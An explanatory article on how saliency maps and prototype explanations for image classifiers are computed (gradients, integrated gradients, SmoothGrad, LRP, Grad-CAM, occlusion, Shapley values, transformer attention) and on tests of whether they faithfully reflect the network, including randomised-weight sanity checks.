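# Saliency maps and prototypes as explanations of neural networks, and how far they can be relied on

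## What saliency maps and prototypes show, and what it means for them to be reliable

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a neural network's output. For a photograph, it is an array of the same height and width with an importance score for each pixel or region, and software usually lays the scores over the photograph as a heat map. A prototype explanation pairs part of the input with a similar part of a training example, such as a bird's head in a new photograph with a bird's head from the training set. Engineers use both to look for faults in image classifiers, and medical researchers have proposed both as aids for doctors using diagnostic software. Both are easy to read because they consist of pieces of images, but they can look right and still misrepresent the network.

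The term "saliency map" has an older meaning in vision science, a map that predicts where people will look first in a scene. Researchers can check such a map against eye-tracking recordings. They have no comparable record of which pixels a neural network relied on, and most disputes about saliency maps as explanations stem from this.

### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a list of raw scores, called logits, one for each class in its training data. The input for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). If the training data covered 200 species of bird, the output is 200 logits. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The probability of "sparrow" can therefore rise merely because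 the logit for "finch" fell. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits rather than probabilities to focus on the class in question, and many later methods do the same.

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Suppose a toy classifier takes two pixels and its logit is 3 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. Its gradient is (3, 0.5), so a small change to the first pixel moves the logit six times as far as the same change to the second. This gradient is the same for every image, but a deep network's gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of very small changes to the given image.

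Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and the responses of one filter at all positions form a grid called a feature map. The first layer of the network in Zeiler and Fergus (2013), *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and produced 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 values. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps from the layer before, so the grids become coarser and the patterns more complicated. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and colour edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. One fifth-layer feature map responded to grass in the background, although the image patches with the strongest responses seemed to have little in common.

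By the last convolutional layer, the bird classifier in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) has reduced a photograph to a 7 by 7 grid with 128, 256 or 512 channels, depending on the version. The list of channel values at one grid position is called a latent patch, "latent" because the values are internal to the network and don't correspond directly to colours.

Dividing the photograph's 224-pixel width by 7 gives each latent patch a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the region that can affect the patch, its receptive field, is far larger. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) showed how to calculate its size in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The table in their *receptive field* code library gives 483 pixels across for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 1,507 for ResNet-152, which Chen and colleagues used in one version of their classifier. Both are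 wide enough that every latent patch can depend on every pixel. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the receptive field in a bell curve, and that the effective region takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. The 32-pixel square is therefore only a fair first guess at what a latent patch depends on.

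### One bird, two explanations

Chen and colleagues use a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow as an example. If someone wants to know why a classifier identified the species correctly, a saliency map might give a location as the explanation, showing the head in red and the rest of the picture in blue.

A prototype explanation adds a comparison. It draws a box around the head in the photograph and shows beside it the head of a clay-coloured sparrow from the training set, with a similarity score of 3.954 in this example. The network also has a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a close lookalike, and the best match for it anywhere in the photograph scores 1.447. The classifier's logits are weighted sums of scores like these.

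*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares saliency maps and prototypes to two estate agents. The first, like a saliency map, tells the client that the price of a house comes from the roof and the backyard. The second, like a prototype network, presents comparable houses and shows how their roofs and backyards led to the price. The analogy is good, but Cynthia Rudin and Chaofan Chen have a stake in it because they helped design the prototype networks it favours.

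Zeiler and Fergus introduced two techniques, deconvolution and occlusion, in November 2013. Deconvolution runs a network's operations in reverse to project the activity of a feature map back onto the pixels. Occlusion slides a grey square over a photograph and records how the output changes. When the square hid a pomeranian's face but left a ball in view, the classifier's answer changed to "tennis ball". A month later, Simonyan and colleagues published the gradient saliency map for deep image classifiers, and credited Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar technique for Bayesian classification. Prototype methods have a longer history in statistics and case-based reasoning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built prototypes into a deep network that sorted handwritten digits by their distance from 15 prototypes, each a whole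 digit. A second network, the decoder, drew the prototypes, but it failed to draw realistic ones for natural photographs. In 2018 Chen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the digit network, dropped the decoder and used parts of real training images as prototypes.

### Why these explanations convince

A user can immediately understand a red patch highlighting a bird's head, whereas other ways of explaining a network require knowing what a channel is, for example, or how to read a plot of weights. A birdwatcher can quickly compare the highlighted area with what a field guide recommends looking at, and a radiologist can similarly check a patch on a scan against what they know. Chen and colleagues emphasize the similarity to expert practice, since radiologists diagnose by comparing a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours.

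The viewer also has to interpret what is highlighted. A viewer may read a red patch on the head as "it saw the beak", but the patch would look the same if the logit depended on the stripe over the eye, the colour of the crown, or the sharp line between a dark head and a pale sky. Prototypes have the same problem. If a prototype is shown as a single training patch, the viewer has to guess whether the likeness lies in shade, shape or texture. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, point out that earlier prototype networks show only one patch for each prototype, and propose showing several, so that a viewer can notice, for example, that all of them are the same shade of blue.

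Errors also get through this way, because the labelled object in most photographs is large, central and sharply outlined, so any procedure that traces outlines will produce a picture that looks like an explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an ordinary edge detector, which has no access to the network, gives results much like those of some saliency methods. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) prints two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". Anyone who saw only the husky map would have found it persuasive. Rudin complains that researchers usually show only the map for the correct class, which leaves readers no way to notice the problem.

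### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that much of the literature had conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about language models, but the same distinction applies to image models.

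*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a case from earlier work in which a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. A saliency map that outlined the wolf would be plausible but unfaithful, and a user might trust the classifier until it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf. A map that highlighted the snow would be faithful, but someone who assumed that the classifier recognised wolves might reject the map as wrong.

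Something close to the second situation occurs in medical imaging. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a page from a British research hub, shows two brain scans that a classifier correctly labelled as cancerous. The highlighted region roughly matches the tumour on one scan but lies on the patient's eyeball on the other. CHAI reads the eyeball map as a correct account of a bad classifier, and adds that the flaw is common enough for researchers to remove eyes and skulls from scans before training. This reading is reasonable, but the map alone cannot establish it, because a faulty explanation method might also misplace the highlight.

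Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They also rule out comparison with human annotations, since these record what a model *should* use. That excludes some popular tests, such as scoring saliency maps by how well they locate the labelled object. A map that outlines the wolf scores well on this test whatever the classifier depends on. A medical review, *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, warns that explanations can look convincing without being faithful, but then recommends checking them against experts' outlines of the lesions. This check would catch cases where the classifier and the map both disagree with the experts, but not cases where the map agrees with them while the classifier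 relies on something else.

Even if people make better decisions when they see an explanation, the explanation may not reflect the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights contain no information about why the model gave any answer. Such highlights might be good enough for some purposes, but not for a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

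What remains is indirect testing, and the arithmetic shows why it has to be indirect. As Wang and colleagues note, an attribution method must find one score for every input feature from a single output, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Researchers therefore assume something about what a faithful explanation would have to be like and look for violations. Jacovi and Goldberg find three such assumptions behind the tests in use:

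- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that changes sharply when the input and output barely change is then unfaithful.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Erasing the parts with the highest scores should then change the output, and erasing those with the lowest should not.

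None of these assumptions is safe. Two networks can reach the same answers by different routes, and pixels don't contribute independently when an eye counts as an eye only because of the face around it. Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse the third assumption. One violation counts against a method, but no number of passed tests proves it faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere. They call for assessing how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, since a saliency method may be reliable enough for one network but useless for another.

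### Post hoc and built-in explanations

A post hoc explanation comes from applying a procedure to a finished model whose training took no account of explanation. Saliency maps are usually post hoc. A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the model computes in producing its output, such as the similarity scores for the sparrow's head.

The designers of prototype networks regard this difference as decisive. Li and colleagues argue that it may be easy to produce several conflicting post hoc explanations that are all convincing but wrong. Rudin argues more generally that every post hoc explanation must differ from the model somewhere, because one that matched the model's computation completely would itself be the model, making the original unnecessary. Users do not know where the two differ, so even if the explanations are right nine times in ten, they cannot tell which ones are wrong.

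That argument works best against explanations that are themselves small models built to imitate a large one. A saliency map does not try to reproduce the network's outputs, and it can be correct about the little it covers while leaving out most of the computation. Rudin's objection to saliency maps is instead that knowing which region matters does not show what the network does with it. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that explanations lose information, but they conclude that researchers should measure how much a given explanation loses, including when it is built into the model. They consider a claim that a model is interpretable by design unproven until someone has tested it. Some researchers, for example, had treated attention weights, the numbers by which certain language models weigh the words of a text, as built-in explanations, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights were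 faithful.

Part of the prototype network's explanation needs no test, because the similarity scores enter the logits and anyone can follow the multiplication. But a person who looks at the two sparrows' heads may conclude that the score came only from the boxed region, although the latent patch used to compute it can depend on the whole photograph. They may also assume that the network compared the heads by the features that make them look alike to a person, when it computed only a distance between two lists of channel values.

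## How saliency methods compute their maps

Saliency methods all score the parts of an image by their importance to one chosen class, but they define importance differently. Some measure how much the class's logit changes when a pixel changes slightly, some hide part of the image and measure how much the logit changes, and some divide the logit among the pixels. In the formulas below, f(x) is the logit for the chosen class, x is the image written as a list of numbers, xᵢ is one number in the list, and x′ is a baseline, a reference input such as a black image that represents the absence of the features.

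### Gradients

Simonyan and colleagues score a pixel by the size of its gradient:

score of a pixel = the largest |∂f/∂xᵢ| among its three colour values

The network first computes f(x). Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, then works back through each layer to find the derivative of the logit with respect to every colour value. This needs only one backward pass, so the maps take little compute. The highest scores mark the pixels where a small change would move the logit most.

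Taking the absolute value of the gradient hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the logit. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs. It suggests this is because a ball may have negative gradients when it is dark against a bright wall and positive ones when it is white against a dark wall, although both are evidence for "ball". The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white in the standard dataset.

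Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the earlier toy classifier, the logit is 3 times the first pixel plus 0.5 times the second, so pixel values of 0.1 and 0.9 give a logit of 0.75. The gradient is (3, 0.5), which is how much the logit changes per unit change in each pixel, and it ranks the first pixel higher. Multiplying each gradient entry by its pixel's value gives 0.3 and 0.45, the amounts the pixels currently contribute to the logit, and this ranks the second pixel higher.

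For a deep network, the product of gradient and input is only an approximation, because the gradient changes as the input changes. If the software codes black as 0, a black ball on a white background gets a score of 0 however much the classifier depends on the ball. Multiplying by the photograph can also copy the photograph's edges into the map, so Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the map's sharpness may have nothing to do with the network.

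### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero even when a feature accounts for the whole output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input, x, goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Deep networks contain many such flat stretches, partly because most use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

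Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients all the way from the baseline to the image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(α) dα, where gᵢ(α) is ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)

With a black baseline, raising α from 0 to 1 fades the photograph in from black. Software approximates the integral by making a series of images between the baseline and the photograph, computing the gradient for each, averaging the gradients and multiplying the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 images usually bring the result within 5% of the exact integral.

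The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Developers can use it to check the approximation and add steps if the sum is off, though a map can satisfy completeness and still mislead.

A linear model shows where the formula comes from. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ at every point on the path, so the integral from 0 to 1 is also wᵢ, and

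IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ

The attributions for all inputs sum to f(x) − f(x′), since the constant c cancels. If the baseline x′ is all zeros, each attribution equals the gradient times the input.

Every score is therefore relative to the baseline, and a pixel that matches the baseline gets 0, so the black ball is still missing from the map when the baseline is black. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition, but they acknowledge that random noise also represents the absence of objects. One advantage they give for black is that it may produce cleaner pictures of edges, which is a reason to find the maps plausible rather than faithful.

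The straight path from baseline to image is also a choice. Someone could brighten the left half of the photograph first and then the right, and the scores would still satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight path because it gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have the same values, and they argued that no other single path always does so. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It proves four new results, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method in a given class that satisfies a given set of axioms. These proofs help a user who already wants those axioms, but they don't show that satisfying the axioms makes a map faithful to the network.

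### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient jumps around over tiny distances, and tested this by changing an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. SmoothGrad averages the swings out:

score of xᵢ = the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over n copies of the image, each with different random noise

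The procedure makes copies of the image with random noise added, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies barely changed the averaged map. This map shows how sensitive the logit is to each pixel, averaged over images close to the original.

Smilkov and colleagues call their account of the speckle a conjecture. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would remove correct information. Their main evidence that SmoothGrad improves on other methods came from looking at 200 random images and judging whether the highlights fell on the object, so it supports plausibility much more than faithfulness. They also found that a map's appearance depends on how the software draws it. A few pixels have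 such large gradients that the rest of the map can come out almost black unless the software caps those values.

### Methods that change the backward pass

Guided backpropagation alters the gradient calculation at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal back through a ReLU if the number that entered it on the forward pass was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, add the condition that the returning signal must be positive too:

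signal passed back = signal received, if the forward input and the signal received are both positive; otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation removes negative signals along the routes it traces from pixel to output. Its maps are much sharper than plain gradient maps, but it is unclear what their values measure. Springenberg and colleagues, who proposed the method, note that the result is not a true gradient. Wang and colleagues point out that it cannot show evidence against a class. The maps also change surprisingly little when researchers scramble a network's weights.

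Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the logit as a quantity to hand back through the network. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units that feed it, and the process repeats until it reaches the pixels. In one common version, the ε rule, unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, zⱼ is the total input to unit j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A pixel's score is the share of the logit that reaches it if every unit splits its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed on the forward pass. Other versions of LRP use other splitting rules. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that, apart from ε and a scaling factor, this version gives the same scores as gradient times input, so agreement between the two methods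 doesn't independently confirm either one.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops at a convolutional layer, usually the last, instead of going back to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose that layer because its feature maps respond to complex patterns such as object parts but still preserve their rough positions. The method gives each feature map a weight and then adds the maps up:

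αₖ = the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions in feature map Aₖ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The weight αₖ is positive if stronger activity in feature map k would raise the logit. The sum is large wherever such feature maps are active, and the final ReLU sets negative totals to zero. The resulting grid is 14 by 14 in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Software then stretches it over the whole photograph, which is why the red patch in a Grad-CAM picture is smooth.

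Some networks average each feature map of their last convolutional layer and compute the logit as a weighted sum of the averages. In these networks, the sum that Grad-CAM passes through the ReLU divides the logit exactly among the grid positions, up to a scaling factor and a constant. In other networks, Grad-CAM's weights are a local approximation, like any gradient. In both cases, the scores apply to grid positions, which have wide receptive fields, rather than to single pixels.

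Grad-CAM maps change with the class being explained. For a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained a map on the dog for "boxer" and a map on the cat for "tiger cat", whereas guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for the two classes. They also multiplied the maps from the two methods together to get a sharp picture confined to the right animal. The fine detail in that picture comes from guided backpropagation, so any doubts about the detail in guided backpropagation maps apply to it too.

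### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion needs no gradients. For a region r,

score of r = f(x) − f(x with r replaced by grey)

Occlusion, as Zeiler and Fergus introduced it, covers one part of an image at a time with a grey square and measures how the network's output changes. The importance it gives each part depends on the size of the square and on the shade of grey, which may be unlike anything in the training images. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced very similar maps to occlusion on their image of a cat and a dog, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

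Hiding one region at a time misses cases where either of two regions would have been enough. Shapley values, from the branch of game theory that deals with sharing the gains of cooperation, cover these by hiding features in every combination. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the features as players in a game and the prediction as the payout. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their real values one after another, and record how much the output changes when each one arrives. Then repeat this for every possible order:

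φᵢ = the average, over all n! orders of the n features, of f(features before i, and i) − f(features before i)

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built the SHAP method on these values and proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only these values have a certain set of desirable properties. SHAP usually compares the prediction with the model's average prediction, whereas the simpler version above compares it with the output for one baseline.

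The exact calculation is infeasible for photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and there are far too many orders to try them all. Software for images instead groups neighbouring pixels that look similar into superpixels and tries only a sample of the combinations. Many of those combinations mix parts of the photograph with parts of the baseline and are unlike anything in the training data, which Sundararajan and colleagues suspect distorts the scores.

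### One function worked by hand

The differences are easier to see in a simple function. Let f(a, b) be the smaller of 1 and a + b, with the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). For example, a could be the evidence from a bird's head and b the evidence from its wing, in a classifier whose score cannot go above 1. The output is 1 for the input and 0 for the baseline.

At (2, 1) the sum is 3, well into the range where the function is flat. A tiny change to a or b doesn't change the output, so the gradient is (0, 0), and so is the gradient multiplied by the input. Occlusion replaces one value at a time with 0. The sum is 1 without a and 2 without b, and the function still returns 1 in both cases, so the occlusion scores are also (0, 0).

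Integrated gradients follows the points (2α, α) from the baseline to the input. The coordinates sum to 3α, so the gradient is (1, 1) until α reaches 1/3 and (0, 0) from then on. Each partial derivative therefore integrates to 1/3. Multiplying by the changes in the two coordinates, 2 and 1, gives attributions of (2/3, 1/3).

Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which a and b can be added. In either order, the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so the values are (1/2, 1/2).

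| Method | Score for a | Score for b | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Effect of a tiny change to the present input |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | Contribution of each value if the present slope held everywhere |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | Drop in output when one feature goes and the other stays |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | Share of the rise as both features grow together from the baseline |
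| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | Average rise when the feature arrives, over both orders |

The calculations are all correct, but they measure different things. The occlusion score shows whether the classifier could manage without the bird's head, and it is zero because the wing alone is enough. The two zeros don't mean that neither part matters, since hiding both takes the output to 0. Dividing the credit between the parts requires one of the last two methods, and the choice depends on whether a should get more because it is larger, or the same as b because b would have been enough without it.

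Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, here 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because only that input limits the output along the path, while Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers were promoting integrated gradients, but they considered a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

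SmoothGrad gives nearly (0, 0) here if the noise is small. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the sum sometimes falls below 1, so the average gradient is about (0.08, 0.08).

LRP can give different results for the same function, depending on how the programmer builds it. One way is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). At (2, 1) the ReLU returns 0, so no relevance passes through it and LRP gives (0, 0). Another way is ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1), which equals the first for all non-negative inputs. Here, a version of LRP that gives constants no share of the relevance sends 3 back through the first ReLU and −2 through the second, splits both amounts two to one between a and b, and ends with (2/3, 1/3). Sundararajan and colleagues regard this kind of dependence as a defect, since the two networks behave identically. The objection is weaker if the goal is to explain the computation inside the network,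 which differs in the two cases.

Much of the disagreement between saliency methods comes from the network's nonlinearity. In a linear model with a baseline of zeros, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion of single features and Shapley values all give feature i the score wᵢxᵢ, its weight times its value.

### Disagreement on real images

Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, measured how much saliency methods disagree on real images. They were interested in using saliency maps as a cheap substitute for hand-drawn outlines of objects. They applied nine methods to the same ResNet-50, with its weights fixed, across thousands of images of birds, everyday objects and underwater scenes. To compare two maps, they kept the high-scoring area of each and divided the overlap by the total area the two covered. This ratio is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

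LIME hides random sets of superpixels and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the overlap ratio for Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4. At a ratio of 0.4, two areas of equal size share about 57% of their pixels. Somani and Prasad report similarly low overlap between other pairs, including SHAP and integrated gradients, but don't give a full table.

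On the same photographs, the average ratio measuring how well each method's map matched the outline of the object was 0.70 for Grad-CAM, 0.55 for integrated gradients, 0.46 for LIME, 0.44 for occlusion and 0.40 for a version of SHAP. A user's impression of whether a network "looks at the object" therefore depends heavily on the choice of method, though these ratios don't measure the methods' faithfulness.

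The maps disagree partly because their shapes differ. Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs, LIME produces blocks with the outlines of superpixels, and integrated gradients produces scattered dots. Two such maps could centre on the same bird's head and still overlap poorly, so a ratio below 0.4 doesn't always mean that the methods pick out different parts of the picture. But Somani and Prasad also describe cases where LIME highlights a different region from Grad-CAM altogether.

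Somani and Prasad suggest treating agreement between methods as a sign that a highlight is stable, though they say it doesn't prove the highlight correct. Agreement can mislead even in this limited role. In the worked example, three of the five methods agree on (0, 0), so a user who followed the majority would conclude that neither input matters.

### Attention maps and patch scores in transformers

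Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which offer another source of maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into equal square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token. It adds one more token, the classification token, and computes the logits from that token's final value. In every layer an operation called attention updates each token with a weighted sum of information from all the tokens:

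update = Σⱼ sⱼ × (token j after a linear transformation)

The weights sⱼ are positive and add up to 1, and the network computes them separately for each image. An attention map displays the weights that the classification token gives to the patches. It requires no extra computation, since the network computes the weights anyway.

In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) consider attention maps partial and insufficient evidence of how a transformer decides, and the way attention is computed supports this view. After the first layer, the token for the patch over a bird's head already contains information from other patches, so a high weight on it in the last layer may reflect something elsewhere in the image. The weight also shows how much information moves but not whether that information raises or lowers the logit for "sparrow", and an ordinary attention map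 is the same for every class.

Attention rollout accounts for the mixing by combining the weights of successive layers to trace information back to the original patches, but it gives the same map for every class. Transformer Attribution combines attention with gradients and LRP-style relevance to produce a map for a chosen class. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compared these methods by blacking out the highest-scoring pixels in steps and tracking the gap between the probabilities of two similar classes. On a vision transformer with ImageNet photographs, Transformer Attribution scored 18.5, rollout 14.7 and a version of Grad-CAM 12.5, where higher is better. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends integrated gradients to several layers, scored highest at 20.1. Three of the four researchers helped invent that method, and the scoring system was new,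 so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

Jeanneret and colleagues take another route and change the network so that its logit is a sum over patches:

logit = Σ over layers Σ over patches (contribution of that patch in that layer)

An ordinary transformer's output can't be written as a sum of contributions from individual patches, because the model mixes patches with one another and then passes the mixture through further nonlinear steps. In the Hindered Transformer, only the classification token collects information through attention. Each patch token goes through the nonlinear steps by itself, and the classification token skips them. The final classification token is therefore a sum of vectors from individual patches, and applying the linear classifier to each vector gives that patch's contribution. The model is somewhat less accurate as a result, but its designers consider the loss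 reasonable.

This is a stronger basis for a map than attention weights alone, because the map shows terms of the sum that produces the logit. The contributions are still not independent, because the attention weights must add up to 1, so a change in one patch shifts the weights of all the others. The network also merges neighbouring patches in its deeper layers, so the map has to divide their joint score equally among them.

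### Where the network looks and what it does there

All of these maps are open to Rudin's objection that they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "husky" and "flute" both highlight the dog, and neither shows why the network chose one label over the other. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their own method does not address how input features interact or what logic the network applies to them.

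In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 vision-language models, which take images and reply in text. They made 3,000 pairs of images with small differences, such as a changed colour or a missing object, and asked the models to describe what had changed. In some cases the attention map highlighted the right region but the text described the wrong attribute. A person who saw only the map would have assumed that the model had understood the change.

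Lv and colleagues show this failure in individual cases but don't report how often it happens. Their overall scores compare the models' answers with the real differences. GLM-4.5V, for instance, detected that the images differed in 92.5% of cases but scored only 58.3% for how well its reasoning matched the visual evidence. The gap between those scores doesn't show how often attention was in the right place. Because attention weights are incomplete evidence, the cases also don't show whether the model misread the region or never used the information it gathered there.

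The best reply to Rudin's objection is to ask a narrower question. "Why husky?" may well highlight the whole dog, but "why husky and not shih-tzu?" should highlight only the parts that separate the two breeds. The simplest way to compute such a map is to replace the logit for one class with the difference between two:

contrast = f_husky(x) − f_shih-tzu(x)

This difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities, so it measures how strongly the network's output favours one class over the other. Integrated gradients suits this purpose because subtracting one class's map from the other's gives the map for the difference, and the scores in that map add up to the change in the log ratio between the baseline and the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues also subtracted maps, for photographs that contained two objects, such as a cat and a dog. Judged by eye, SmoothGrad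 separated the objects best and guided backpropagation worst. But they rescaled each map before subtracting, so the colours in their maps do not show how much each pixel contributed to the log ratio.

Elisha and colleagues argue that many disputes about saliency maps arise because the map addresses a different question from the one the viewer has in mind. They adapted existing methods to explain contrasts such as "why sports car and not convertible?" and tested them with the same procedure of blacking out pixels. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 22.6, SHAP 15.9 and integrated gradients 13.5, so integrated gradients did not produce the best contrast maps on this test, despite its neat arithmetic.

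Subtracting one class's map from another's addresses part of the objection. If the maps for "husky" and "flute" are nearly identical, almost nothing remains, and the user at least learns that the maps don't explain the choice. If the difference between the maps for "husky" and "shih-tzu" highlights the eyes, the user learns something that the map of the whole dog did not show. But the difference still doesn't show whether the colour of the eyes matters or only their shape. To find out, someone has to change only the colour and run the network again.

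## Testing maps on networks with random weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a saliency map that reflects what it has learned should change if those weights are destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, computing the maps again and comparing them with the originals. For some popular methods, the new maps looked almost the same as the old ones, although the networks could no longer recognise anything.

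### The experiment

The main network in the experiment was Inception v3, a classifier trained on the photographs of ImageNet. With its trained weights, it ranks the correct class among its top five for 93.9% of test photographs. Adebayo and colleagues replaced these weights with random ones in 17 stages, a procedure they call cascading randomisation. They started with the layer that computes the logits, and each later stage also randomised the next block down, until no trained weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others, to find out which layers each method's maps depended on. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

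Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with four similarity scores. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which rank the pixels in each map by value and compare the rankings. One keeps the signs of the attributions, and the other ignores them, so that strong evidence against a class ranks as high as equally strong evidence for it. The third score, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the average brightness of the maps patch by patch, along with how their values vary together. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. As a baseline for "no similarity", they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four scores averaged within 0.002 of zero.

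Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as random weights replaced the trained ones, so Adebayo and colleagues say that these two methods pass. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, fail because their maps did not change however much of the network was random. The layer-by-layer version of the test gave similar results. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than that of plain gradients, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed high, close to those of the two methods that failed.

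Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. A viewer could still make out the bird in their maps for a photograph of a junco after several stages of randomisation, and the scores that ignore signs stayed high. But the rank correlation that takes signs into account fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues took a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones and made a guided backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then replaced all the network's weights with random ones and made the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist reassured by the first map would have been just as reassured by the second, even though it came from a network that could not estimate age.

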